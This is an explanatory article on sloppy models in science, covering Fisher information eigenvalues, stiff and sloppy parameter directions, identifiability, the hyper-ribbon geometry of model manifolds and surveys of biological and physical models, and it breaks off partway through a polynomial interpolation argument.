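# Sloppy Models and Hyper-Ribbon Geometry: Stiff and Sloppy Parameters in Science and Machine Learning

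## How a model's predictions depend on its parameters

A sloppy model is a mathematical model whose predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of its parameters and very little on the others. Physicists first described this pattern while fitting models of biochemical networks in living cells, where most parameters are reaction rates that are hard to measure directly. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) lists later examples in quantum Monte Carlo calculations, models of the forces between atoms, particle accelerator design and insect flight. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) adds a neural network to the examples.

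Sloppy models can predict well even when fitting them to data leaves most of their parameters almost undetermined. A biologist may find that a rate in a model could be ten times larger or smaller without spoiling the fit, provided other rates change to compensate, and yet the model predicts the next experiment correctly. This can happen when the next experiment depends on the same few combinations of parameters as the earlier data.

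### From predictions to the Fisher information matrix

A parametric model turns a list of N parameters, written θ, into predictions. In the simplest case it gives one number y(tᵢ, θ) for each of M measurement times. Real measurements scatter, so the model also needs an assumption about noise, and the usual one is that each data point dᵢ equals the prediction plus a random error:

dᵢ = y(tᵢ, θ) + ξᵢ

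The errors ξᵢ are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability of the data is then proportional to exp(−C), where C is the least-squares cost:

C(θ) = Σᵢ (dᵢ − y(tᵢ, θ))² / 2σ²

Minimising the cost therefore gives the most likely parameters.

The cost compares a model with data. Comparing the model at one parameter setting with the same model at another takes a different quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(x|θ) is the probability of an outcome x at parameters θ, the divergence is

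D(θ‖θ′) = Σₓ p(x|θ) [log p(x|θ) − log p(x|θ′)]

This divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio of θ to θ′ for one observation generated at θ. It adds across independent repetitions, so with a divergence of 0.03, about a hundred repetitions would give an average log-ratio of 3, or odds of roughly 20 to 1. *The geometry of sloppiness* (Dufresne, Harrington and Raman, 2016) shows that for Gaussian noise, the divergence is half the squared distance between the two sets of predictions, with distance measured in units of σ.

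Now let θ′ differ from θ by a small shift δ. The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and can never be negative, so its expansion has no linear term, and the leading term is quadratic:

D ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

The N-by-N matrix F is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how distinguishable the model's predictions become when its parameters change slightly. (Some papers print this expansion without the ½. With the standard definition of F, the factor belongs there.) For Gaussian noise F has a simple form,

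F = JᵀJ / σ²

where J is the Jacobian, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which prediction i changes with parameter j. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026), a paper on pruning formulas fitted to data, writes F as a sum with one term per observation. Every independent measurement adds its own contribution, and none can subtract.

The observed data do not appear in JᵀJ, so a modeller can compute F before running the experiment. F is closely related to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2010) shows that the two are equal when the model reproduces the data exactly. Otherwise the Hessian has an extra term, proportional to the remaining misfit, that is usually small when the fit is good.

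Since F is symmetric, it has N mutually perpendicular eigenvectors in parameter space, and the quadratic form has no cross terms along these directions. A step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ produces a divergence of ½λs². Around the best fit, the likelihood therefore falls off as exp(−½λs²), a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√λ. This standard deviation is the error bar along the eigenvector, so an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller means an error bar ten times longer. In matrix terms, the inverse of F is the covariance matrix of the estimated parameters. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) note in the primer *Think before you fit* that this relation is exact for models linear in their parameters and only approximate for nonlinear ones with finite data.

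### Two decaying exponentials

The field's standard toy model has two parameters. Picture two radioactive substances, present in equal amounts, and a detector that registers only their total activity:

y(t) = exp(−at) + exp(−bt)

Suppose the true decay rates are a = 1 and b = 1.2, the measurements are taken at t = 0.5, 1 and 2, and the noise is σ = 0.01. Differentiating the predictions with respect to a and b gives the Jacobian in the last two columns.

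| t | Prediction | Change per unit of a | Change per unit of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.155 | −0.303 | −0.274 |
| 1 | 0.669 | −0.368 | −0.301 |
| 2 | 0.226 | −0.271 | −0.181 |

The two columns are nearly proportional. Raising a or b lowers all three predictions in almost the same pattern, so an increase in one rate can nearly cancel the effect of a decrease in the other. Dividing JᵀJ by σ² = 0.0001 gives a Fisher matrix with diagonal entries of 3,006 and 1,989 and off-diagonal entries of 2,431. Its eigenvalues are about 4,980 and 13.7.

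The eigenvector with eigenvalue 4,980 is (0.78, 0.63), so moving along it raises both rates, a and b. The error bar in this direction is 1/√4,980, or about 0.014. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 13.7 is (−0.63, 0.78), which lowers a while raising b, and the error bar in this direction is about 0.27.

| Step of 0.1 | New a | New b | Change at t = 0.5 | Change at t = 1 | Change at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
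| Both rates up | 1.078 | 1.263 | −0.040 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| a down, b up | 0.937 | 1.278 | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

In the first row, every prediction moves by three to five times the noise and the divergence is 23, so a single run of the experiment would be enough to detect the change. In the second row, no prediction moves by more than about half the noise. The divergence is only 0.15, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about twenty repetitions.

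With the usual one-parameter error bars, the estimates are a = 1 ± 0.17 and b = 1.2 ± 0.21. These error bars are correct within the quadratic approximation, but they leave out the correlation of −0.99 between the errors in a and b. Because of this correlation, the combination 0.78a + 0.63b is known much more precisely, with an uncertainty of only 0.014.

### Stiff directions, sloppy directions and sloppy models

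A parameter combination with a large Fisher eigenvalue is a stiff direction, and one with a small eigenvalue is a sloppy direction. When fitting error is plotted over parameter space, the region of good fits looks like a long, narrow canyon, with the sloppy direction running along the floor and the stiff direction going up the wall.

The ratio of the two eigenvalues in the example is about 364, which is modest. *Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* (2026) reports a ratio of about 100 for its own model and calls it only mildly sloppy. Ratios above a million are common for sloppy models with around ten parameters, according to *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024).

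A model is sloppy in the full sense when its eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each parameter combination matters less than the one before it by a broadly similar factor. Seeing this pattern requires more than two eigenvalues. A large ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues is not enough, because one redundant parameter in an otherwise well-behaved model would also produce it, with a single tiny eigenvalue and the rest clustered at much larger values.

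Kumar, Parimi and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy*, computed the eigenvalue spectrum of an eleven-parameter model of an electrical generator, observed from three to five seconds after a disturbance. The eigenvalues range from 140 down to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, a span of eleven orders of magnitude. The widest gap between neighbours is a factor of about 80, so the eigenvalues are unevenly spaced but don't split into two groups. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, found the same kind of spectrum across a collection of biological models.

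Without a gap between the eigenvalues, the line between stiff and sloppy is a convention. An earlier study of the same generator used a cut-off of 0.01 and described the model as effectively six-dimensional. When Kumar and colleagues reproduced the calculation, the sixth eigenvalue was 0.0093, so a strict count gives five dimensions. The difference has no physical significance. A sensible cut-off depends on how precise the measurements are and what the modeller wants to predict.

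### Structural and practical identifiability

Sloppiness is easy to confuse with the older idea of identifiability. A model's parameters are structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine them uniquely, and practically identifiable if finite, noisy data determine them to a useful precision.

A model can fail the structural test because some of its parameters are redundant. Preston and colleagues give the example θ₁ exp(θ₂x + θ₃), in which raising θ₃ has exactly the same effect as multiplying θ₁ by a constant, so no experiment that records only this output can separate the two. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) concludes that collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem, and that the modeller has to change the model or measure something else.

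The two-exponential model nearly passes the structural test. Swapping a and b leaves every prediction unchanged, so data can determine the pair of rates but not which one is a and which is b. Dufresne and colleagues prove that perfect readings at two different times are enough to determine the pair. For example, if p = exp(−a/2) and q = exp(−b/2), the reading at t = 0.5 is p + q and the reading at t = 1 is p² + q². Together they give the product pq, and the sum and product of two numbers determine them up to order.

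The same algebra shows why noise is so damaging here. Separating p from q requires computing (p − q)², which equals twice the second reading minus the square of the first. At the true rates this is 0.0033. An error of 0.01 in the second reading alone changes it by 0.02, six times its true value, and can easily make it negative, in which case no pair of rates fits both readings. The model is structurally identifiable up to swapping the two rates, but the difference between them is practically impossible to estimate at this noise level.

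Researchers define practical identifiability differently. Preston and colleagues require uncertainty to be acceptably low for the purpose at hand. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) require only that every parameter have a finite confidence interval. They distrust the Fisher matrix as a test of this because it approximates the cost as a quadratic function, and a nonlinear model's actual cost can depart from that approximation within a single error bar.

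In the example, the Fisher error bar along the sloppy direction is 0.27 both ways. Following the canyon floor until the predictions have moved by a total of one standard deviation of noise gives the true extent, which is about 0.17 on the side where the rates move apart. On the other side it is about 0.45, because the canyon runs through a = b to the mirror-image solution. Wieland and colleagues recommend the profile likelihood, which is slower to compute but follows the canyon's bend. It fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time and records how much the cost function increases.

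Sloppiness concerns the ratios between eigenvalues, whereas practical identifiability depends on their absolute size. Reducing the noise in the example from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases both eigenvalues ten-thousandfold. Their ratio is still 364, but the larger error bar shrinks to 0.0027, so both rates are known well. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) warns against drawing conclusions about unique parameter values from a sloppy spectrum alone. For example, Quinn and colleagues class the standard cosmological model fitted to the cosmic microwave background as sloppy, but the measurements are precise enough to determine all of its parameters.

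### The rescaling objection

Defining sloppiness by eigenvalues poses a serious difficulty because they depend on how the modeller chooses to write the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues raise this themselves in their 2015 review. Switching one rate constant from hertz to kilohertz multiplies its row and column in the Fisher matrix by 1,000 without changing any prediction.

Suppose the rates in the example are per second and the experimenter records b in thousands per second, so that 1.2 becomes 0.0012. The eigenvalues become about 2 billion and 34, and their ratio rises from 364 to 58 million. A change of parameters can also remove the sloppiness. If the new parameters are the stiff combination divided by 0.014 and the sloppy combination divided by 0.27, both eigenvalues are 1.

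The spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues can depend on the choice of parameters, even without unusual units. In the slides *'Sloppy Model' Nonlinear Fits*, James P. Sethna, Transtrum and colleagues (2014) consider fitting a polynomial. If the parameters are the coefficients of 1, x, x² and so on, the Hessian is the Hilbert matrix, a textbook example of a matrix with widely spread eigenvalues. If the same polynomials are written as sums of orthogonal polynomials, the Hessian becomes the identity matrix, although the set of possible curves hasn't changed.

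A partial defence is to use the logarithms of the parameters, which is common practice for positive quantities such as rates. Changing units then adds a constant to each logarithm and does not change the eigenvalues. In the example, the logarithms give eigenvalues of about 5,850 and 16.8, with a ratio of 349, close to the original. But taking logarithms is still a choice, and Dufresne and colleagues prefer to make the choice explicit. They define sloppiness as a mismatch between two distances on parameter space, one that comes from the noisy predictions and one that the modeller supplies as a reference. Modellers who quote eigenvalue ratios are using ordinary Euclidean distance as the reference, usually without mentioning it.

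### The model manifold and the hyper-ribbon

The stronger reply is to work in prediction space instead of parameter space. The M predictions are the coordinates, so each point represents everything the model predicts at one parameter setting. As the parameters run over all their allowed values, the point traces out a surface called the model manifold. Fitting means finding the point on this surface nearest to the data. Parameters only label the points, much as latitude and longitude label places on the Earth, so relabelling doesn't change the surface. For example, describing the two substances by half-lives instead of decay rates gives the same surface with the same widths.

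With three measurement times, the two-exponential manifold is a curved sheet in three-dimensional space. It has edges, and each edge is a simpler model with one parameter fewer:

- As b goes to infinity, the second substance vanishes before the first reading, leaving exp(−at).
- At b = 0 the second substance never decays, leaving 1 + exp(−at).
- At a = b the model becomes 2 exp(−at). Here the sheet folds, since (a, b) and (b, a) give the same predictions.

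The fold is an unusual edge because no parameter takes an extreme value there. The two columns of the Jacobian are equal on the fold, so the smaller Fisher eigenvalue is exactly zero, although perfect data would still determine the rates. A zero eigenvalue may therefore mark an edge if it occurs only at isolated places, whereas one that persists throughout parameter space indicates redundant parameters.

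The point a = 1, b = 1.2 lies very near the fold. The closest single-rate model, 2 exp(−1.095t), is a distance of 0.0026 from it in prediction space, about a quarter of the noise, so three readings could not rule out equal rates. The sheet is about 3.5 long from corner to corner. Its width through the point, measured at right angles to the stiff direction from the fold to the b = infinity edge, is about 0.43. The sheet is therefore about eight times as long as it is wide, whereas the eigenvalues imply a ratio of √364, or about 19. Transtrum and colleagues note in the 2010 paper that this toy model's coordinate grid is extremely skewed near the fold, and the local matrix reflects that skew.

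Edges also explain why a confidence interval can be infinite. The nearest point on the b = infinity edge is about 0.40 away. If the noise were 0.4 instead of 0.01, an arbitrarily large b would fit within one standard deviation, and the data would set no useful upper limit on it. The Fisher matrix would still give b a finite error bar of about 8, because it contains no information about where the surface ends.

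For models with more parameters, researchers measure widths with geodesics, the shortest paths within a curved surface. From a central point, they trace a geodesic in both directions, starting along an eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, and measure its length in prediction space from edge to edge. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2009), in *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?*, did this for a sum of exponentials with an eight-dimensional manifold and found that the widths decreased steadily over about four orders of magnitude. They named the shape a hyper-ribbon. A ribbon is longer than it is wide and wider than it is thick, and a hyper-ribbon extends this pattern to more dimensions, with each width smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor. The two-exponential sheet has too few dimensions to show this pattern.

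The measured widths also closely followed the square roots of the Fisher eigenvalues when the parameters were expressed as logarithms. Transtrum and colleagues found the same agreement in 2010 for a small neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and two outputs, using its untransformed connection weights. So the parameters people naturally write down do seem to reveal the shape of the surface, although the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. But in a model of growth-factor signalling in rat cells, the geodesic widths had the same spacing as the eigenvalue estimates but were several orders of magnitude smaller, probably because the starting point was close to a corner of the manifold.

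The widths of a model manifold don't depend on the units of the parameters, but they can be measured only if the manifold has edges. A straight line with unrestricted slope and intercept, measured at two times, can produce any pair of predictions, so its manifold is the entire plane and has no finite width. The manifold also changes with the choice of measurement times, and the noise level sets the scale for judging which widths matter. A hyper-ribbon is therefore a property of a model together with an experiment. For models whose predictions vary smoothly with time or another control variable, *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models* (2018) proves that bounds on the successive widths shrink geometrically.

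## Surveys of fitted models in biology and other sciences

### A model of growth-factor signalling

The biochemical model that started this research describes how PC12 cells, a laboratory line from a rat tumour, respond to two signalling proteins. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes the cells divide, and nerve growth factor (NGF) makes them turn into nerve-like cells. Both signals reach an enzyme called Erk through overlapping chains of other proteins. EGF switches Erk on briefly, while NGF keeps it on. *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (Brown, Hill and colleagues, 2004) described the network with 28 differential equations and 48 rate constants, few of which anyone had measured precisely.

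They fitted the model to 68 data points in 14 time series, which four laboratories had collected in seven experiments. The data came in a variety of units, so they also had to fit 11 scale factors, for a total of 59 adjustable numbers. Two of them had already replaced the real data with abundant, perfect data generated from the model itself, and the model stayed just as sloppy, so having nearly as many adjustable numbers as data points does not explain the loose parameters.

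The team made predictions from many parameter sets rather than a single best fit. They generated the sets with a random walk through parameter space that visited each set with probability proportional to exp(−C), where C is the least-squares cost, so it mostly visited sets that fit the data well. The walk produced more than 15,000 sets, and the team kept 704 that were far enough apart in the walk to count as independent. They then ran the model with all 704 sets, using the average of the results as the prediction and the scatter as its uncertainty.

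The fit left the individual rate constants very poorly constrained. Gutenkunst and colleagues report that the 95% confidence interval for each of the 48 constants spans more than a factor of 50. In slides on the same fit, Sethna, who coauthored both papers, says that some constants vary by a factor of a million and that only four or five parameter combinations are stiff. The quadratic approximation gives even wider error bars, spanning at least a factor of 1,000 for each constant.

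Because the analysis uses logarithms of the rate constants, each combination is a product or ratio of their powers. Suppose two proteins bind at one rate and separate at another, and only the balance between bound and unbound matters. Doubling both rates does not change that balance, so their ratio is stiff and their product is sloppy. The stiffest combination in the PC12 model is a similar ratio with more terms, in which the rates that switch off the proteins Ras and Raf are divided by the rates that switch them on. Biologists already knew that mutations in these proteins can make cells cancerous, but Brown and colleagues identified the two proteins from the time series alone.

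The model clearly predicted that Erk would still switch off after EGF if the enzyme PI3K was blocked. The researchers had suspected that a side branch of the network running through PI3K shut Erk down, in which case blocking PI3K should keep Erk on and make EGF turn the cells into nerve-like ones. They tested the prediction by treating PC12 cells with a PI3K inhibitor. Erk switched off, and the cells did not change type.

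The agreement is qualitative, covering the shape of the response but not exact amounts. It is still impressive because the prediction contradicted the researchers' own guess and came from a model whose rates were uncertain by orders of magnitude. The scatter among the 704 runs also showed which predictions were less certain, which a single best fit could not have done. For example, the model predicted that blocking another protein, Rap1, would make the response to NGF brief, but the outcome was ambiguous at two standard deviations.

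### Seventeen models from systems biology

To find out whether the PC12 model was a special case, Gutenkunst and colleagues collected 17 models, mostly from BioModels, an online database of published models. The models cover circadian rhythms, cell division, metabolism and signalling. All are systems of ordinary differential equations, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. In most cases the original modellers had not systematically fitted or measured the parameters.

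The survey therefore needed a measure that did not depend on each model's own data. Gutenkunst and colleagues asked how much a model's behaviour changes when its parameters θ move away from their published values θ*:

χ²(θ) = 1/(2 N_c N_s) · Σ (1/T_c) ∫ [(y_sc(θ, t) − y_sc(θ*, t)) / σ_s]² dt

Here y_sc is the amount of molecule s under experimental condition c, σ_s is the largest value that amount reaches, and the integral runs over the duration T_c of the experiment. The sum covers all N_s molecules in the model and, where feasible, all N_c conditions in the original publication. In effect, each model is fitted to a perfect, continuous recording of every molecule it contains. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues called this "complete and perfect data" in a 2006 talk, *Sloppiness is universal in systems biology*. Such data make the parameters easier to constrain, so if small eigenvalues still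 appear, missing measurements cannot be the explanation.

The next step was to take second derivatives of χ² with respect to the logarithms of the parameters, so that the choice of units would not matter. Because the fit is perfect at θ*, the resulting Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix.

All 17 models had sloppy spectra. In 16 of them, the eigenvalues spanned more than a factor of a million, so the region of parameter space with similar behaviour was more than 1,000 times as long in its sloppiest direction as in its stiffest. Most eigenvectors mixed many parameters in a nearly random way, which made them harder to interpret than the Ras and Raf example might suggest. Gutenkunst and colleagues doubt that the eigenvectors are much use for simplifying a model.

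They also calculated how well a very large experiment would determine the parameters, assuming 100 data points per parameter, each with a 10% error. For most of the models, many parameters still had a 95% confidence interval whose upper end was more than twice its lower end. This threshold is fairly strict, since a biologist might be happy with a rate known to within a factor of two. But some parameters were far less certain than that, and no laboratory collects this much data for a model with 50 parameters.

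Gutenkunst and colleagues also found the same kind of spectrum in fits to real measurements. They analysed many different sets of binding parameters, published by Brodersen and colleagues in 1987, that all acceptably fitted data on haemoglobin and albumin, two blood proteins.

### Why one unmeasured rate can spoil a prediction

Since fitting constrains the rates so poorly, the obvious remedy is to measure each one directly. Gutenkunst and colleagues tested this on the PC12 model by predicting Erk activity with PI3K blocked, which depends on only 24 of the 48 rate constants. They used hypothetical measurements centred on the best-fit values, drew 1,000 random parameter sets within the stated precision, and looked at how far the predicted time courses spread.

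| Source of the rates | Precision of the rates | Prediction of Erk activity |
|---|---|---|
| Collective fit to the original experiments | None better than a factor of 50 | Tight |
| Direct measurement of all 24 | All within 25% | Tight |
| Direct measurement of 23, an educated guess for one | 23 precise, one within a 1,000-fold range | Too wide to be useful |

The guessed rate in the last row governs how fast Raf activates the next protein in the chain. Each rate in that row has a narrower range than in the collective fit, but the prediction is far worse. Leaving out any one of about 18 of the 24 rates has a similar effect.

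The two-exponential model from the previous section shows how this can happen. Fitting its three readings gives decay rates of a = 1 ± 0.17 and b = 1.2 ± 0.21. Suppose the experimenter wants to predict the total activity at t = 1.5, when nobody took a reading. The errors in a and b nearly cancel, so the uncertainty of the prediction is only about 0.008. If the experimenter instead uses values from another laboratory, which measured b exactly and a to within 0.1, both rates are better known, but the uncertainty at t = 1.5 is 0.033, about four times as much.

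The difference comes from the shape of the cloud of acceptable parameters. A collective fit leaves a long, thin cloud along the sloppy direction, where predictions hardly change. Direct measurement leaves a cloud stretched along the axis of the least certain parameter, and moving along that axis usually also moves the model in the stiff direction, where predictions change quickly. In the example, changing a alone by 0.1 moves the model 0.078 in the stiff direction, where the fit allowed an error of only 0.014. Direct measurements would predict as precisely as the fit only if they determined both rates to within about 0.02, roughly ten times better than the fit did.

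With 24 rates instead of two, a parameter axis can deviate from a sloppy direction in many more ways. To check the alignment, Gutenkunst and colleagues divided how far a parameter can move alone before the behaviour changes by a set amount by how far it can move when all the others adjust to compensate. This ratio is 1 when the axis lies along an eigenvector. It is about 0.11 for both rates in the two-exponential model, and very few parameters in the 17 models had ratios close to 1.

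Brown and colleagues had found the same contrast. Changing one rate constant by a factor of two while holding the rest fixed significantly worsened the fit for 37 of the 48 constants, although each had an error bar of at least a factor of 1,000. When they judged the model only by Erk activity, the number fell to nine. A parameter's apparent sensitivity therefore depends on which outputs are considered and whether the other parameters can vary.

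All this favours experiments on the behaviour of the whole network over measurements of isolated rates, at least when the aim is prediction. Separately, researchers disagree about whether well-chosen whole-network experiments could also determine this model's rates.

### Spectra from physics and engineering

Quinn and colleagues collect spectra from models outside biology, including a formula for the forces between atoms, the standard cosmological model, and models of electrical power systems and a particle accelerator. The models make different kinds of predictions. The PC12 model predicts a number for each protein at each time. The cosmological model predicts a probability distribution over maps of the sky's microwave temperature, and the Ising model, a standard description of magnetism, predicts one over arrangements of tiny magnets. Because eigenvalues depend on the choice of parameters,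 their exact spans can't be compared fairly between fields, but all these spectra decline gradually without a clear cut-off.

Quinn and colleagues use sloppiness to explain why models with many parameters often predict better than traditional statistics would suggest. Most parameters added to a sloppy model can hardly change its predictions, so they do little to improve or harm the fit. The traditional worry is that extra parameters fit the noise, and Transtrum and colleagues recall that Enrico Fermi discouraged Freeman Dyson by quoting John von Neumann's remark, "with four parameters I can fit an elephant". Because of this worry, standard criteria for choosing between models add a fixed penalty for every parameter, but their derivations assume plentiful, informative data. On Quinn and colleagues' account, a simpler model may be preferable because people can understand it, even if the larger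 one would not overfit.

### A mildly sloppy model of scientific teams

Some models with several parameters are much less sloppy. *Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* describes how research teams form. Each new paper starts with the team from a randomly chosen earlier paper. An entirely new team may replace it, the same team may publish again, or its membership may change. The five parameters are the chances of the first two outcomes and, for the third, the chance that a member leaves, the average number who join and the chance that someone who joins is a newcomer. The researchers fitted the model to 1,317 papers by 1,872 authors from a Spanish institute for complex systems.

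Using logarithms of the parameters, they obtained these eigenvalues:

| Parameter combination | Eigenvalue | Relative error bar |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the newcomer chance | 4,363 | 1.5% |
| Number joining relative to the chance of leaving | 2,235 | 2.1% |
| Joining and leaving up together, newcomer chance down | 681 | 3.8% |
| Mainly the chance of an exact repeat | 284 | 5.9% |
| The chance of an entirely new team | 43 | 15% |

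In the collaboration model, the largest eigenvalue is about 100 times the smallest, and even the least constrained combination of parameters has an error bar of only 15%. The spread is smaller than in other models partly because this one has just five parameters. Each eigenvalue is on average about a third of the one before it, so if that pattern continued to eleven parameters, the spread would be about 100,000. The model would still be far less sloppy than the eleven-parameter generator model in the previous section, which has a spread of about 100 billion.

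The choice of data probably explains much of the rest. The researchers summarised the publication record with six statistics and designed five of them to track one parameter each. Gutenkunst and colleagues had noted in 2007 that experiments which measure each parameter separately will not produce a sloppy spectrum. The separation is imperfect here because nobody knows which earlier paper served as the template for a new one. The statistic for departures barely responds to the true chance of leaving, and the estimates of joining and leaving have a correlation of 0.90.

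The model is wrong in several ways even though its parameters are well determined. It overestimates the average team size, and only four of the 17 yearly values fall inside its predicted range. Statistical tests also reject its distributions of team size and of papers per author. The real record has more single-author papers and more very large teams than the model predicts.

### What the surveys can support

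It is striking that all seventeen models were sloppy, but the models are not independent of one another. They include the PC12 model that suggested the idea. Four others describe circadian rhythms and four describe cell division, often with similar equations. The study of interatomic potentials that first extended the pattern to physics shares two authors, Brown and Sethna, with the PC12 paper.

There may also be a subtler selection effect. Gutenkunst and colleagues note that modellers often borrow some rates from other cell types, set whole groups of rates equal and adjust a few key ones until the model works. They suggest that this succeeds because the models are sloppy, so one adjustable parameter per stiff direction is enough. If they are right, models that need every parameter to be accurate would be much harder to get working, and fewer of them would reach a database.

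The surveys establish that sloppiness is common among published scientific models, but they don't explain it. Showing that it has a common cause requires a mathematical argument. Gutenkunst and colleagues use "universal" in the statistical physics sense of a shared property with a deep common cause, and they allow that some models may not be sloppy. They weakened one simple explanation, that sloppiness comes from wide differences in reaction speeds and concentrations. When they set all of these to one in the PC12 model, it remained sloppy.

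Transtrum and colleagues go further and argue that sloppiness is why the universe is comprehensible. A survey of models is weak evidence for that, because people tend to model things they have some hope of understanding, and a spectrum calculated from a model's equations describes the real cell or power grid only as well as the equations do. The PI3K experiment is better evidence about nature, because the cells could have behaved differently from the prediction, but it tested only one prediction in one cell line.

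### Prediction and mechanism

Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, accept that sloppiness helps models predict, but they object to what modellers may conclude from it. If a model's output is insensitive to most combinations of its parameters, reproducing that output reveals little about the parameters' values. It therefore can't establish that the processes they describe operate in the cell, and a different mechanism might fit just as well.

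One example is the cell cycle in frog eggs, where the protein cyclin B builds up until a molecular switch flips, and then breaks down. One model follows the reactions inside the switch and has 13 free parameters. A second replaces those reactions with the switch's measured response and has only three. Both produce nearly the same oscillations.

Gelens and colleagues then asked which rates of cyclin production and breakdown give a cycle of about 40 minutes. The range is broad in the detailed model, because changes inside the switch can compensate for changes in these rates, and much narrower in the smaller model. Matching the cycle time is therefore poor evidence for any particular set of reactions inside the switch. The detailed model is still needed to explain how the switch arises, and further measurements could constrain its parameters.

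Gutenkunst and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that a model can fit and predict well while being wrong in important ways, for instance when it represents two parallel pathways as one with adjusted rates. They valued predictions over parameters for practical reasons. Biologists usually want to know what a cell will do after a drug or a mutation, and they can use a model to predict this, with reliable error bars, long before they know its rates. A failed prediction also shows that something is missing from the model. Waiting to learn every rate would delay these tests, and a single missing rate could still ruin the predictions.

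The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a modeller can conclude from a good fit, and the PC12 work includes an example. When Brown and colleagues deleted the PI3K loop from their equations, the lowest achievable cost rose by only about 30% and the predictions stayed much the same. A model with the loop had fitted the original data, but those data provided little evidence that the loop controlled Erk. The inhibitor experiment tested this directly by blocking PI3K in living cells, and Erk still switched off.

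## Mathematical explanations of the hyper-ribbon shape

The surveys found sloppy spectra in many fields but could not explain them, and researchers have since worked out two explanations. The first is smoothness. If a model's predictions change smoothly with time, those at neighbouring times cannot differ much, however many parameters the model has. The second is coarse measurement. A model may respond to each parameter separately when observers measure every small step, yet become sloppy when they measure only the overall result.

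### Smooth predictions

Quinn and colleagues give the simplest version of the smoothness argument. Suppose a model predicts a curve y(t), with time shifted and rescaled so that all the measurements lie between −T and T, where T is less than 1. If the curve is smooth enough, it equals its Taylor series:

y(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³ + …

The coefficients depend on the model's parameters. The smoothness condition keeps every coefficient between −1 and 1 for all parameter values. This rules out rapid wiggles, which require large high-order coefficients.

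Now drop every term from order N onwards. The term of order k is never larger than Tᵏ, so the dropped terms add up to at most

Tᴺ + Tᴺ⁺¹ + Tᴺ⁺² + … = Tᴺ / (1 − T)

For T = 0.5, this maximum error is 0.0625 with five terms and about 0.002 with ten. Eight terms bring it below 0.01. If the noise in each reading is 0.01, a polynomial with eight coefficients matches the predictions of even a thousand-parameter model to within the noise.

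This limits how many parameter combinations can matter, but it doesn't yet explain why their importance falls step by step. That comes from the way the coefficients determine the predictions. With three terms and readings at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the predictions are

y(−0.5) = a₀ − 0.5a₁ + 0.25a₂

y(0) = a₀

y(0.5) = a₀ + 0.5a₁ + 0.25a₂

The numbers multiplying the coefficients form a Vandermonde matrix, in which each row contains the successive powers of one measurement time. The matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions.

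| Singular value | Pattern across the three predictions | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.76 | +0.59, +0.56, +0.59 | Raises it |
| 0.71 | −0.71, 0, +0.71 | Tilts it |
| 0.20 | +0.40, −0.83, +0.40 | Bends it |

The allowed coefficients fill a cube, and the matrix turns this cube into a slanted box that is long in the first direction and thin in the third. The curve can't bend much because y(−0.5) − 2y(0) + y(0.5) equals 0.5a₂, which is never larger than 0.5. For three unrelated numbers between −1 and 1, the same expression could be as large as 4.

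More readings add thinner directions. Readings at five evenly spaced times from −0.5 to 0.5 give singular values of 2.25, 0.81, 0.24, 0.058 and 0.011, each roughly three to five times smaller than the one before.

The dropped terms loosen these limits. With three terms kept and T = 0.5, the dropped terms can shift each prediction by up to 0.25, which is more than the smallest singular value. But the widths keep their order when calculated directly from the whole series. With only three terms, the predictions can range over 4.0 when they all rise together, 1.4 when they tilt and 0.41 when they bend. With every term, these widths are 4.2, 1.9 and 0.54.

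The two-exponential model from the first section meets a condition of this kind for all positive decay rates. If the Taylor series is centred on the midpoint of the readings, t = 1.25, the coefficient of order k for exp(−at) has size exp(−1.25a)aᵏ/k!. Raising a increases aᵏ but shrinks the exponential, and the size never exceeds 1/1.25ᵏ. If time is measured in units of 1.25, every coefficient of a single exponential therefore lies between −1 and 1, and T is 0.6. The model can therefore have a narrow range of predictions even though its parameters have no upper limit.

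The limit is weaker when the readings cover a wider range of times. Readings taken at times from 0.1 to 10 would give T = 0.98, and each extra term would reduce the maximum error by only 2%.

### How each reading narrows the rest

In 2009, Transtrum and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a model's other predictions can vary after a few are fixed. Fixing the prediction at one time sets one coordinate in prediction space and so cuts a slice through the model manifold. The range of predictions still possible at another time is a width of that slice.

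Exactly one polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through n readings. A standard theorem gives the gap between this polynomial P and the true curve f at any other time t:

f(t) − P(t) = (t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ) × f⁽ⁿ⁾(ξ)/n!

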